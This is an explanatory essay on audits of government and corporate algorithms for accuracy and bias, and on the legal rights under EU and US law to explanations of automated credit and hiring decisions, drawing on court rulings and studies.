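The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that only three of the nine met all the court's basic requirements. The requirements also covered matters such as data protection and computer security, so the other six agencies had not necessarily failed to test their algorithms. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. For three of those six, which handled housing benefits, state pensions and support for businesses during the pandemic, the court's summary mentions only weak computer controls.

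Two of the other failures are more relevant:

- The police did not check for bias in a system that forecasts where and when incidents are likely.
- The National Office for Identity Data could not independently verify that an outsourced algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly. The court warned that this could lead to discrimination.

Three of the nine algorithms in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) passed, including an automated system that decides whether people are medically fit to drive. So an agency can meet the requirements even when its system makes important decisions about people. The court found the response of the police and the migration service to its criticisms particularly worrying.

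The court chose the nine partly because they had a large effect on citizens or a high risk of misuse, so they were not a random sample. Some were simple, such as one that matches traffic fines to vehicle registration numbers, so the results are weak evidence about agencies that say their models are too complex to explain.

A later investigation, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), covered far more systems but in less detail. Seventy government organisations told the court about 433 AI systems they were using or had used. They said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of them. The court concluded that the government didn't know whether many of its systems worked as intended.

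This comes closer to supporting the word "usually", and it is fairly credible because the organisations were admitting a failure. But an agency can measure a model's accuracy without formally assessing its risks, or write a risk assessment without running any tests. Also, 167 of the systems were still experimental, some of which may not yet have affected anyone.

Only 5% of the systems, about 22, appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register. Someone who relied on the register would have missed more than 400 systems and would not have known whether anyone had tested them.

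Smart Cities Dive reports that the state comptroller found in a follow-up audit that New York City's technology office had still not completed procedures for monitoring the accuracy and bias of AI tools. The comptroller first recommended better AI governance in 2023. Individual departments may have run their own tests, but without a common procedure it is harder to know what they checked.

### British recruitment software

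The ICO, the British data protection regulator, found that companies that make recruitment software did a lot of testing. For *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), its auditors read the companies' documents and interviewed their staff between August 2023 and May 2024. The companies had usually tested their tools' accuracy before launch, and most repeated the tests afterwards. They also usually checked for bias by comparing selection rates between groups, often using the four-fifths rule. When they found a problem, they could generally show what they had done about it.

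Among the exceptions, one company launched a tool without a planned accuracy test and relied on it being "at least better than random". The tool gave recruiters only indicative grades, which they could correct, but the ICO said that better than random would usually be too low a standard for a system that makes decisions alone.

Another company used a tool to search a large database for suitable job candidates. It tested the tool's accuracy itself but hired an outside firm to test for bias, and that firm used only artificial data. The company also guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity and let recruiters filter people by those guesses.

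Several other companies used such guesses, often based on names, to check for bias. The errors can hide a real difference between groups. Suppose a tool selects 60% of group A and 42% of group B, a ratio of 0.70. If the groups are the same size and the company puts a random 20% of each into the wrong one, the measured rates are

- group A: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 42% = 56.4%
- group B: 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 60% = 45.6%

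The company ran the analysis and measured a ratio of 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the result was wrong because the data was poor. The ICO found that very few companies had properly considered the risk of missing bias in this way.

The audits produced 296 recommendations. The companies fully accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the rest. Many concerned privacy notices, contracts and the collection of unnecessary data, so the total is not a count of missing tests.

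The audits also can't support a precise estimate. The ICO's announcement (2024) describes the sample only as "several" providers and developers. All of them had agreed to the inspections, and companies with something to hide may have been less willing. The ICO also left out tools that used generative AI or biometric data, which can be especially hard to explain. Still, the results make it difficult to argue that companies in this industry generally ignore accuracy and bias.

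### New York's missing hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare the tools' results for different groups every year, and to post a summary online. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and the required notices to job seekers from 13 (3%).

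Many of the 95% of employers that appear to have broken the law may not have been covered by it. The law applies only if an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this description, so two companies could use the same software and only one might need an audit.

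*Null Compliance* gives several other explanations for a missing report. An employer may not use an automated tool, may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or completed the audit and decided that publishing the results was too risky. The paper uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer has complied.

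Employers have a financial reason to keep bad results private. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer that expects a bad result also has a reason not to test at all. A missing report could therefore mean that the employer did not test its tool or that it hid the results.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for reports published up to early November 2024. They found 44, from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published a report. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications, but not all such software would fall under the law.

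A published audit may contain little evidence of how a tool treats an employer's own applicants. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that contains few or none of its own records. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records from real hiring, and in some of these the auditors had generated applicants' scores at random. Counting published audits can therefore overstate or understate how many employers have tested their tools.

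Another problem was that in 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.80, and there are also 25 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 25 were women, the ratio would be 0.64 if the tool rejected them all (a selection rate for women of 40/125, or 32%) and 1.04 if it selected them all (65/125, or 52%).

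Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for audits that reported how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% if the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others. These percentages are limits on how many ratios could have been below 0.8, not estimates of how many tools discriminate.

Employers do publish some unfavourable results. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The student study's 13 distinct reports contained 386 ratios, about 30 each. Although 96% of these ratios were above 0.8, the average report still contained about one low ratio.

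New York City did little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the state comptroller's review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the state's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the responsible department.

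The 17 problems may not have involved 17 employers, and an employer that broke the publication rules may still have tested its tool. The comptroller's sample also excluded employers that had published nothing. The city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

### Organisations that buy their models

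An organisation that rents a model may be unable to run some analyses. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out that several companies may control different parts of one automated decision. The buyer's records often include an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, thresholds and settings that affected the result. If the vendor has since replaced the model, the buyer may be unable to reproduce a disputed decision.

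New York's law places its duties on employers, but most of them rent their tools from vendors. *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's training data or the workings of its software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool and what evidence to collect.

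Contracts can make the problem worse. The ICO found that some software companies had tried to make recruiters responsible for all legal compliance, often through vague contracts. The Dutch migration service and identity office had both outsourced algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what.

Even organisations with experienced model-validation teams may depend on outside vendors. Crosman (2026), in *The risks of the Workday AI lawsuit for banks*, reports that scores of American banks, including many of the largest, use Workday's human-resources software. The Workday lawsuit raises the question of who is liable when such software causes disparate impact. A bank that understands its credit model well could still know very little about the software that screens its job applicants.

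Lack of access prevents some analyses, such as tracing a prediction to training records. But a buyer can still compare selection rates between groups using its own decisions, if it has reliable information about who belongs to each group. If the software accepts test cases, the buyer can also run what-if tests. The Dutch identity office, for example, could in principle have submitted photographs of people with different skin tones and compared the rejection rates.

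A buyer can also ask for more access before signing a contract. The ICO advises recruiters to request test results from software companies, and the Netherlands Court of Audit recommends written agreements and continuous checks that suppliers follow them. A lender that says it can't investigate a refusal may be telling the truth, but it may have accepted that limitation when it chose the vendor.

### Whether "usually" is justified

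None of these studies sampled organisations that had cited opacity as an excuse and checked whether they had run the analyses, so there is no good basis for saying that such organisations have usually not run them. They could be more careless than other organisations, or they could just use more complex models.

How often organisations run these analyses also depends on the analysis. Most of the recruitment companies that the ICO inspected had tested accuracy, and many had compared groups. Tracing predictions to training records was rare even among the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about their use of explanations. Most organisations may well skip that analysis, but most probably run basic accuracy tests, at least among banks and established software companies.

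The evidence supports the narrower criticism that some organisations have used models without basic tests, and others have relied on tests that could easily miss a serious problem. Outsiders often can't tell a careful organisation from a careless one, because both may publish nothing.

A regulator could test the original claim by collecting complaints in which an organisation had said that nobody could explain a model's output, choosing 100 of those organisations at random, and demanding any test results dated before the disputed decision. If an organisation had none, the regulator would check whether a vendor had prevented testing. If 65 of the 100 had not run a particular analysis, the 95% confidence interval would be about 56% to 74%, which would justify the word "usually" for that analysis.

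## What law requires when a model is hard to explain

A lender in the European Union or the United States can't lawfully withhold its reasons for refusing credit just because its model is complicated. EU law gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, and American law has required lenders to give specific reasons since the 1970s. Neither bans opaque models, and companies still have considerable choice about what to tell people.

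### A €10 phone contract in Vienna

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that it didn't have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret.

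It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. According to the judgment in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false, since the real assessment had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts.)

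CK won in October 2019, when Austria's Federal Administrative Court found a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. But the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, on the ground that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new. CK challenged that refusal, and the next court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert listed:

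- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

So that CK could check these, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Austrian court then asked the CJEU what the law required.

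The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and the complexity of the calculation doesn't release the company from this duty. The court reasoned that people also have a right to contest such decisions, and can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for them.

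Sending CK the formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. It left the Austrian judges to decide whether this would be adequate for CK, and it didn't specify who should choose which changes to report. If Dun & Bradstreet chose, it could report the effect of a different address and leave out the effect of her sex.

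The company also can't decide for itself that a trade secret outweighs CK's rights. It has to give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much CK may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

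This is strong legal authority against using complexity as an excuse. But such a right can work slowly. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the CJEU's answer.

### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Credit agencies could once easily answer requests for an explanation by saying that they supplied a score and the bank made the decision.

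After a bank refused a loan to a woman scored by SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in people's protection. In that case, SCHUFA would not have to explain its formula, and the bank could not explain it because it had never seen it.

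Credit agencies elsewhere have since lost on the same point. A ruling published by noyb (2025), a privacy campaign group, found that a company had broken the GDPR by automatically calculating and passing on a "RiskIndicator", and by not telling the person concerned about the automated decision or its logic. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes another agency that denied making automated decisions, but the court disagreed because other companies relied heavily on its scores.

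A lender with its own model might still avoid these rules by having a loan officer examine each file and make the final decision, since the decision is then no longer solely automated. The reasoning in the SCHUFA case suggests that the rules should apply if the officer approves whatever the model recommends, though that case concerned a score from a separate agency.

### New rules for European borrowers

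EU countries have had to apply a new Consumer Credit Directive since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), borrowers can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Borrowers can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the decision.

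These rights apply whenever an assessment involves automated processing, so a lender can't avoid them by adding a loan officer. But the directive doesn't cover loans secured on a home, so a European in the refused homeowner's position would have to rely on other law.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, including assessing people's creditworthiness. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision needn't be fully automated.

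*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. This is persuasive for ordinary consumer loans, but less so for loans secured on a home, where a loan officer's involvement might take the decision outside the GDPR's rules as well, so that Article 86 could apply.

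It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed parts of it, didn't postpone Article 86. But it did postpone the rules that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until then, so nobody can use the right. An applicant could answer that legislators postponed only the sections they named. Until a court or an amendment settles the point, it would be unwise to rely on Article 86.

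### Specific reasons under American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the notice to give the principal reasons, and a lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender needn't explain *how* a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable even though the applicant might not know whether it was too short or too long.

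In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, issued a circular applying this duty to complex algorithms. The CFPB said that a lender's failure to understand its own model was no defence, and that a lender couldn't use a model if doing so prevented the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. Lenders that relied on post-hoc explanations had to be able to check that the explanations were accurate, which the CFPB warned might not be possible for some models.

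The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders lost a clear statement of how the bureau read the law, which had also been useful for applicants to cite. But the circular had only interpreted existing duties, so withdrawing it didn't change them. The act still requires specific reasons, with no exception for complicated models. A lender that told the homeowner "the algorithm decided" would still break the law, as it would have in 2022, though the bureau may be less likely to pursue it.

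The rules on discrimination have changed more. In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so a neutral rule no longer violates the regulation because of its unequal results. Refusing people because of their race or sex is still illegal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The homeowner may also have a claim under the Fair Housing Act, which covers loans secured on a house. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this act allows disparate-impact claims. Some states also have their own rules, as Earnest's settlement over its lending models showed.

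The duty to give reasons requires a lender to analyze one applicant's case, while a disparate-impact claim requires comparing groups. After the April rule, lenders have less legal incentive to make that comparison.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, would have given people broader rights. Organisations would have had to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision about matters such as credit, jobs or housing, let them correct wrong data and, where feasible, let them appeal to a human. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 and changed it in 2026, so the original text shows what a state might demand but isn't a reliable guide to current Colorado law.

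### Using attribution to choose the reasons

The commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to pick reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and report the biggest shortfalls. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. These are two baselines, and they can give different reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 155 points and the applicant has 120:

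| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 75 | 15 | 95 | 35 |
| Card balances | 40 | 60 | 20 | 65 | 25 |
| Age of accounts | 20 | 25 | 5 | 50 | 30 |

A notice with two reasons would list card balances and payment history under the first baseline, but payment history and age of accounts under the second. The commentary accepts either method, and any other that gives substantially similar results.

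Marginal SHAP gives exactly these shortfalls for a model that only adds up points, if the lender uses the same comparison group. So attribution can meet the American duty for a scorecard, or for an explainable boosting machine without terms for pairs of features. When a model's features act together, the commentary gives no method for dividing their joint effect. A lender can still compute SHAP scores, but Shanklin and colleagues showed that another reasonable method may identify different factors.

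Conditional SHAP would be a risky choice for a lender, because it can attribute a prediction to a feature the model doesn't use, and the lender can't truthfully tell an applicant that it considered that feature.

European law requires more than a list of factors. SHAP scores of 0.06 for card balances and 0.04 for missed payments would mean little to CK without an explanation of what they measure and whom the company compared her with. The scores might also reveal almost nothing reliable about how the model would treat anyone else, as Günther and colleagues proved for some kinds of model. A few accurate what-if results would fit the CJEU's suggestion better, and anyone at the company could check them by running the model again.

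### An error somewhere nearby

Even a lawful explanation may not help the applicant win. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what an applicant would have to show to get a decision overturned by the lender's own standards. They distinguish two ways for a decision to be wrong:

- It may not follow from the applicant's true features. If people with those features default 20% of the time and the lender accepts anyone below 25%, a refusal is wrong in this sense.
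- It may misjudge what the applicant will actually do. Someone with a true risk of 30% may still repay, so a refusal can follow from the features and be wrong about the person.

Selbst and Barocas argued that explanations help people contest decisions by revealing rules that clash with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that such clashes can reveal errors but prove that the errors may lie elsewhere.

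Suppose a lender gives a rejected applicant a counterfactual explanation that $50 more income would have led to approval. The applicant objects that two people who differ only by $50 in income should get the same decision. If so, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it might be the approval, and the lender could treat both people alike by refusing them both.

LIME gives even weaker grounds. Its scores might show that asking for a larger loan would lower the applicant's estimated risk. If risk really never falls as loans grow, and LIME's linear model fits closely enough, the black box must be wrong for some similar application. But the black box may have given this applicant a risk of 31% when the true figure is 29%. Both are above the 25% threshold, so correcting the error would not change the refusal.

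These results depend on the applicant's common sense being correct. It may not be, and in that case the clash proves nothing. For example, a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old are very similar, but a lender can have good legal reasons to treat them differently.

Requiring an explanation to be enough to overturn a decision sets a high standard, though. An applicant who points to a strange rule may persuade the lender to review the decision, and the review may find the decisive error. Explanations can also support an objection to the rule itself. If a counterfactual shows that the result would have been different had the applicant been of another race, the applicant needn't prove that the risk estimate was inaccurate. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside.

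### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision: disagreement among equally good models, wrong data, and relevant facts that the model ignored.

**Disagreement among models.** Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start it off. A lender could repeat its training process 100 times and get 100 models that predict about equally well but disagree about some applicants. Suppose 70 of them refuse the homeowner and 30 approve. If approval is correct given the homeowner's features, the 70 are wrong, and if refusal is correct, the 30 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this homeowner. In general,

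chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve) and (share that refuse)

The 30% chance comes from picking a model at random. It isn't the chance that the refusal is wrong, because the calculation doesn't show which group of models is right. The better complaint is that the result depended on a random number, which is no reason to refuse anyone. That seems to justify a careful review, but it's less clear that it justifies a loan.

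Agreement between the models wouldn't prove the refusal right either. If all 100 learned from the same bad target, as the hospital's health score did, they could all make the same mistake.

If the lender's file shows somebody else's debt, and the model approves the application once the debt is removed, the homeowner has a very strong case. The lender could reject that case only by doubting the model it relies on. To make the case, the homeowner needs to see the data and find out what the model returns for the corrected file, but nobody has to understand how the model works. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people test a limited number of alternative inputs for this purpose.

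A model uses only the features its developers chose, so its predictions can leave out relevant evidence. A student flagged for cheating by software might have dated drafts of the essay, and a borrower refused a loan might have a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that taking extra facts into account can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker predicts as well as possible from the information available.

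The proof assumes that the decision-maker has the extra facts about everyone and knows how to weigh them. Real applicants send only documents that help them, and the lender has no model that includes a job contract as a feature. So the applicant has to argue that the contract changes the risk enough, and the lender has to use judgement.

The table compares all this evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish |
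|---|---|
| LIME scores that clash with a correct intuition | The model's estimate is wrong for someone similar |
| A counterfactual that clashes with a correct intuition | The decision is wrong for someone similar |
| Equally good models that disagree | A model chosen at random could well be wrong about this applicant |
| Wrong data that changed the result | This decision doesn't follow from the applicant's true features |
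| Important facts the model ignored | This decision would be different with fuller information |

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all of this evidence. The argument is strongest for errors in a person's data, because people have an express right to see their data and the CJEU has confirmed that they must be able to check it. The right to express a point of view gives some support to a right to submit new facts. The case for a right to learn about disagreement among models is weaker, because the CJEU required an account of the procedure a company *actually applied*, and a company that trained only one model never applied the others it could have trained.

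American law deals with errors in credit data separately from the notice of reasons. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If the dispute succeeds, the agency corrects the report, but the applicant may have to apply again to get the loan.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

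Developers who use SHAP to debug a model want to find its faults, but a lender explaining a refusal may not want to reveal them, because any fault could help the applicant challenge the decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this conflict of interest makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for meeting legal transparency duties. Several explanations of one decision may be defensible, and the lender can pick the one that suits it. A dishonest lender could also manipulate an explanation to hide what its model does.

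Dun & Bradstreet's dealings with CK show how little an applicant can do about a bad explanation. The company gave her a favourable score and a bland statement about equal weights, but neither matched the assessment that led to her being refused a contract. She found out something was wrong only because the refusal so obviously contradicted the score. An explanation that named a plausible but minor factor would have been much harder to challenge.

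Bordt and colleagues doubt that checking explanations would solve the problem. An examiner can usually confirm only that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would do better to test the decisions directly. They conclude that anyone who deploys a black box has considerable discretion, and that a society unwilling to allow that discretion should forbid black boxes and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models.

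That goes further than necessary for every refusal letter. A regulator could reduce the lender's discretion by fixing the method and the comparison group in advance. The commentary on Regulation B does much the same for scorecards, though it still allows a choice of baselines. The regulator could also require lenders to answer what-if questions that the applicant chooses. The lender might lie, but an inspector with access to the model could catch this by running the same cases.

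### Justifying the decision as well as explaining it

Górski thinks technical explanations don't give borrowers what they need. A bank might tell a 55-year-old that age contributed 40% to the rejection of their loan application, or that it would have approved the loan if they were 50. Both statements could be true and easy to understand, yet neither shows that the bank was entitled to count age in that way. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which the bank formally complies but the customer gains nothing.

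As a remedy, Górski proposes reading the right to explanation as including a legal justification. The proposal relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. Judges may reach a verdict partly by intuition, but they have to defend it with law and evidence. A lender would likewise have to defend its decision by legal and social standards, however the model produced it. The Consumer Credit Directive sets some of those standards by requiring lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a borrower's finances, and only what is necessary and proportionate.

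If an explanation only had to justify a decision, it could rest on a respectable reason that played no part in the decision, like that of the judge who always cites a lack of remorse. The CJEU guards against this by requiring an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". But the court didn't say that an explanation must also prove the decision justified, so Górski's reading goes beyond the judgment.

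A refusal letter could do both jobs without describing the whole model. The homeowner's lender could write that it estimated a 31% risk of serious arrears and refuses anyone above 25%. It could add that the estimate would have been 24% without the missed payment recorded in March. It could also enclose the homeowner's 23 inputs, explain why it considers missed payments relevant, and say how to correct an error or send further evidence. If the missed payment was the bank's mistake, the homeowner would know what to dispute.
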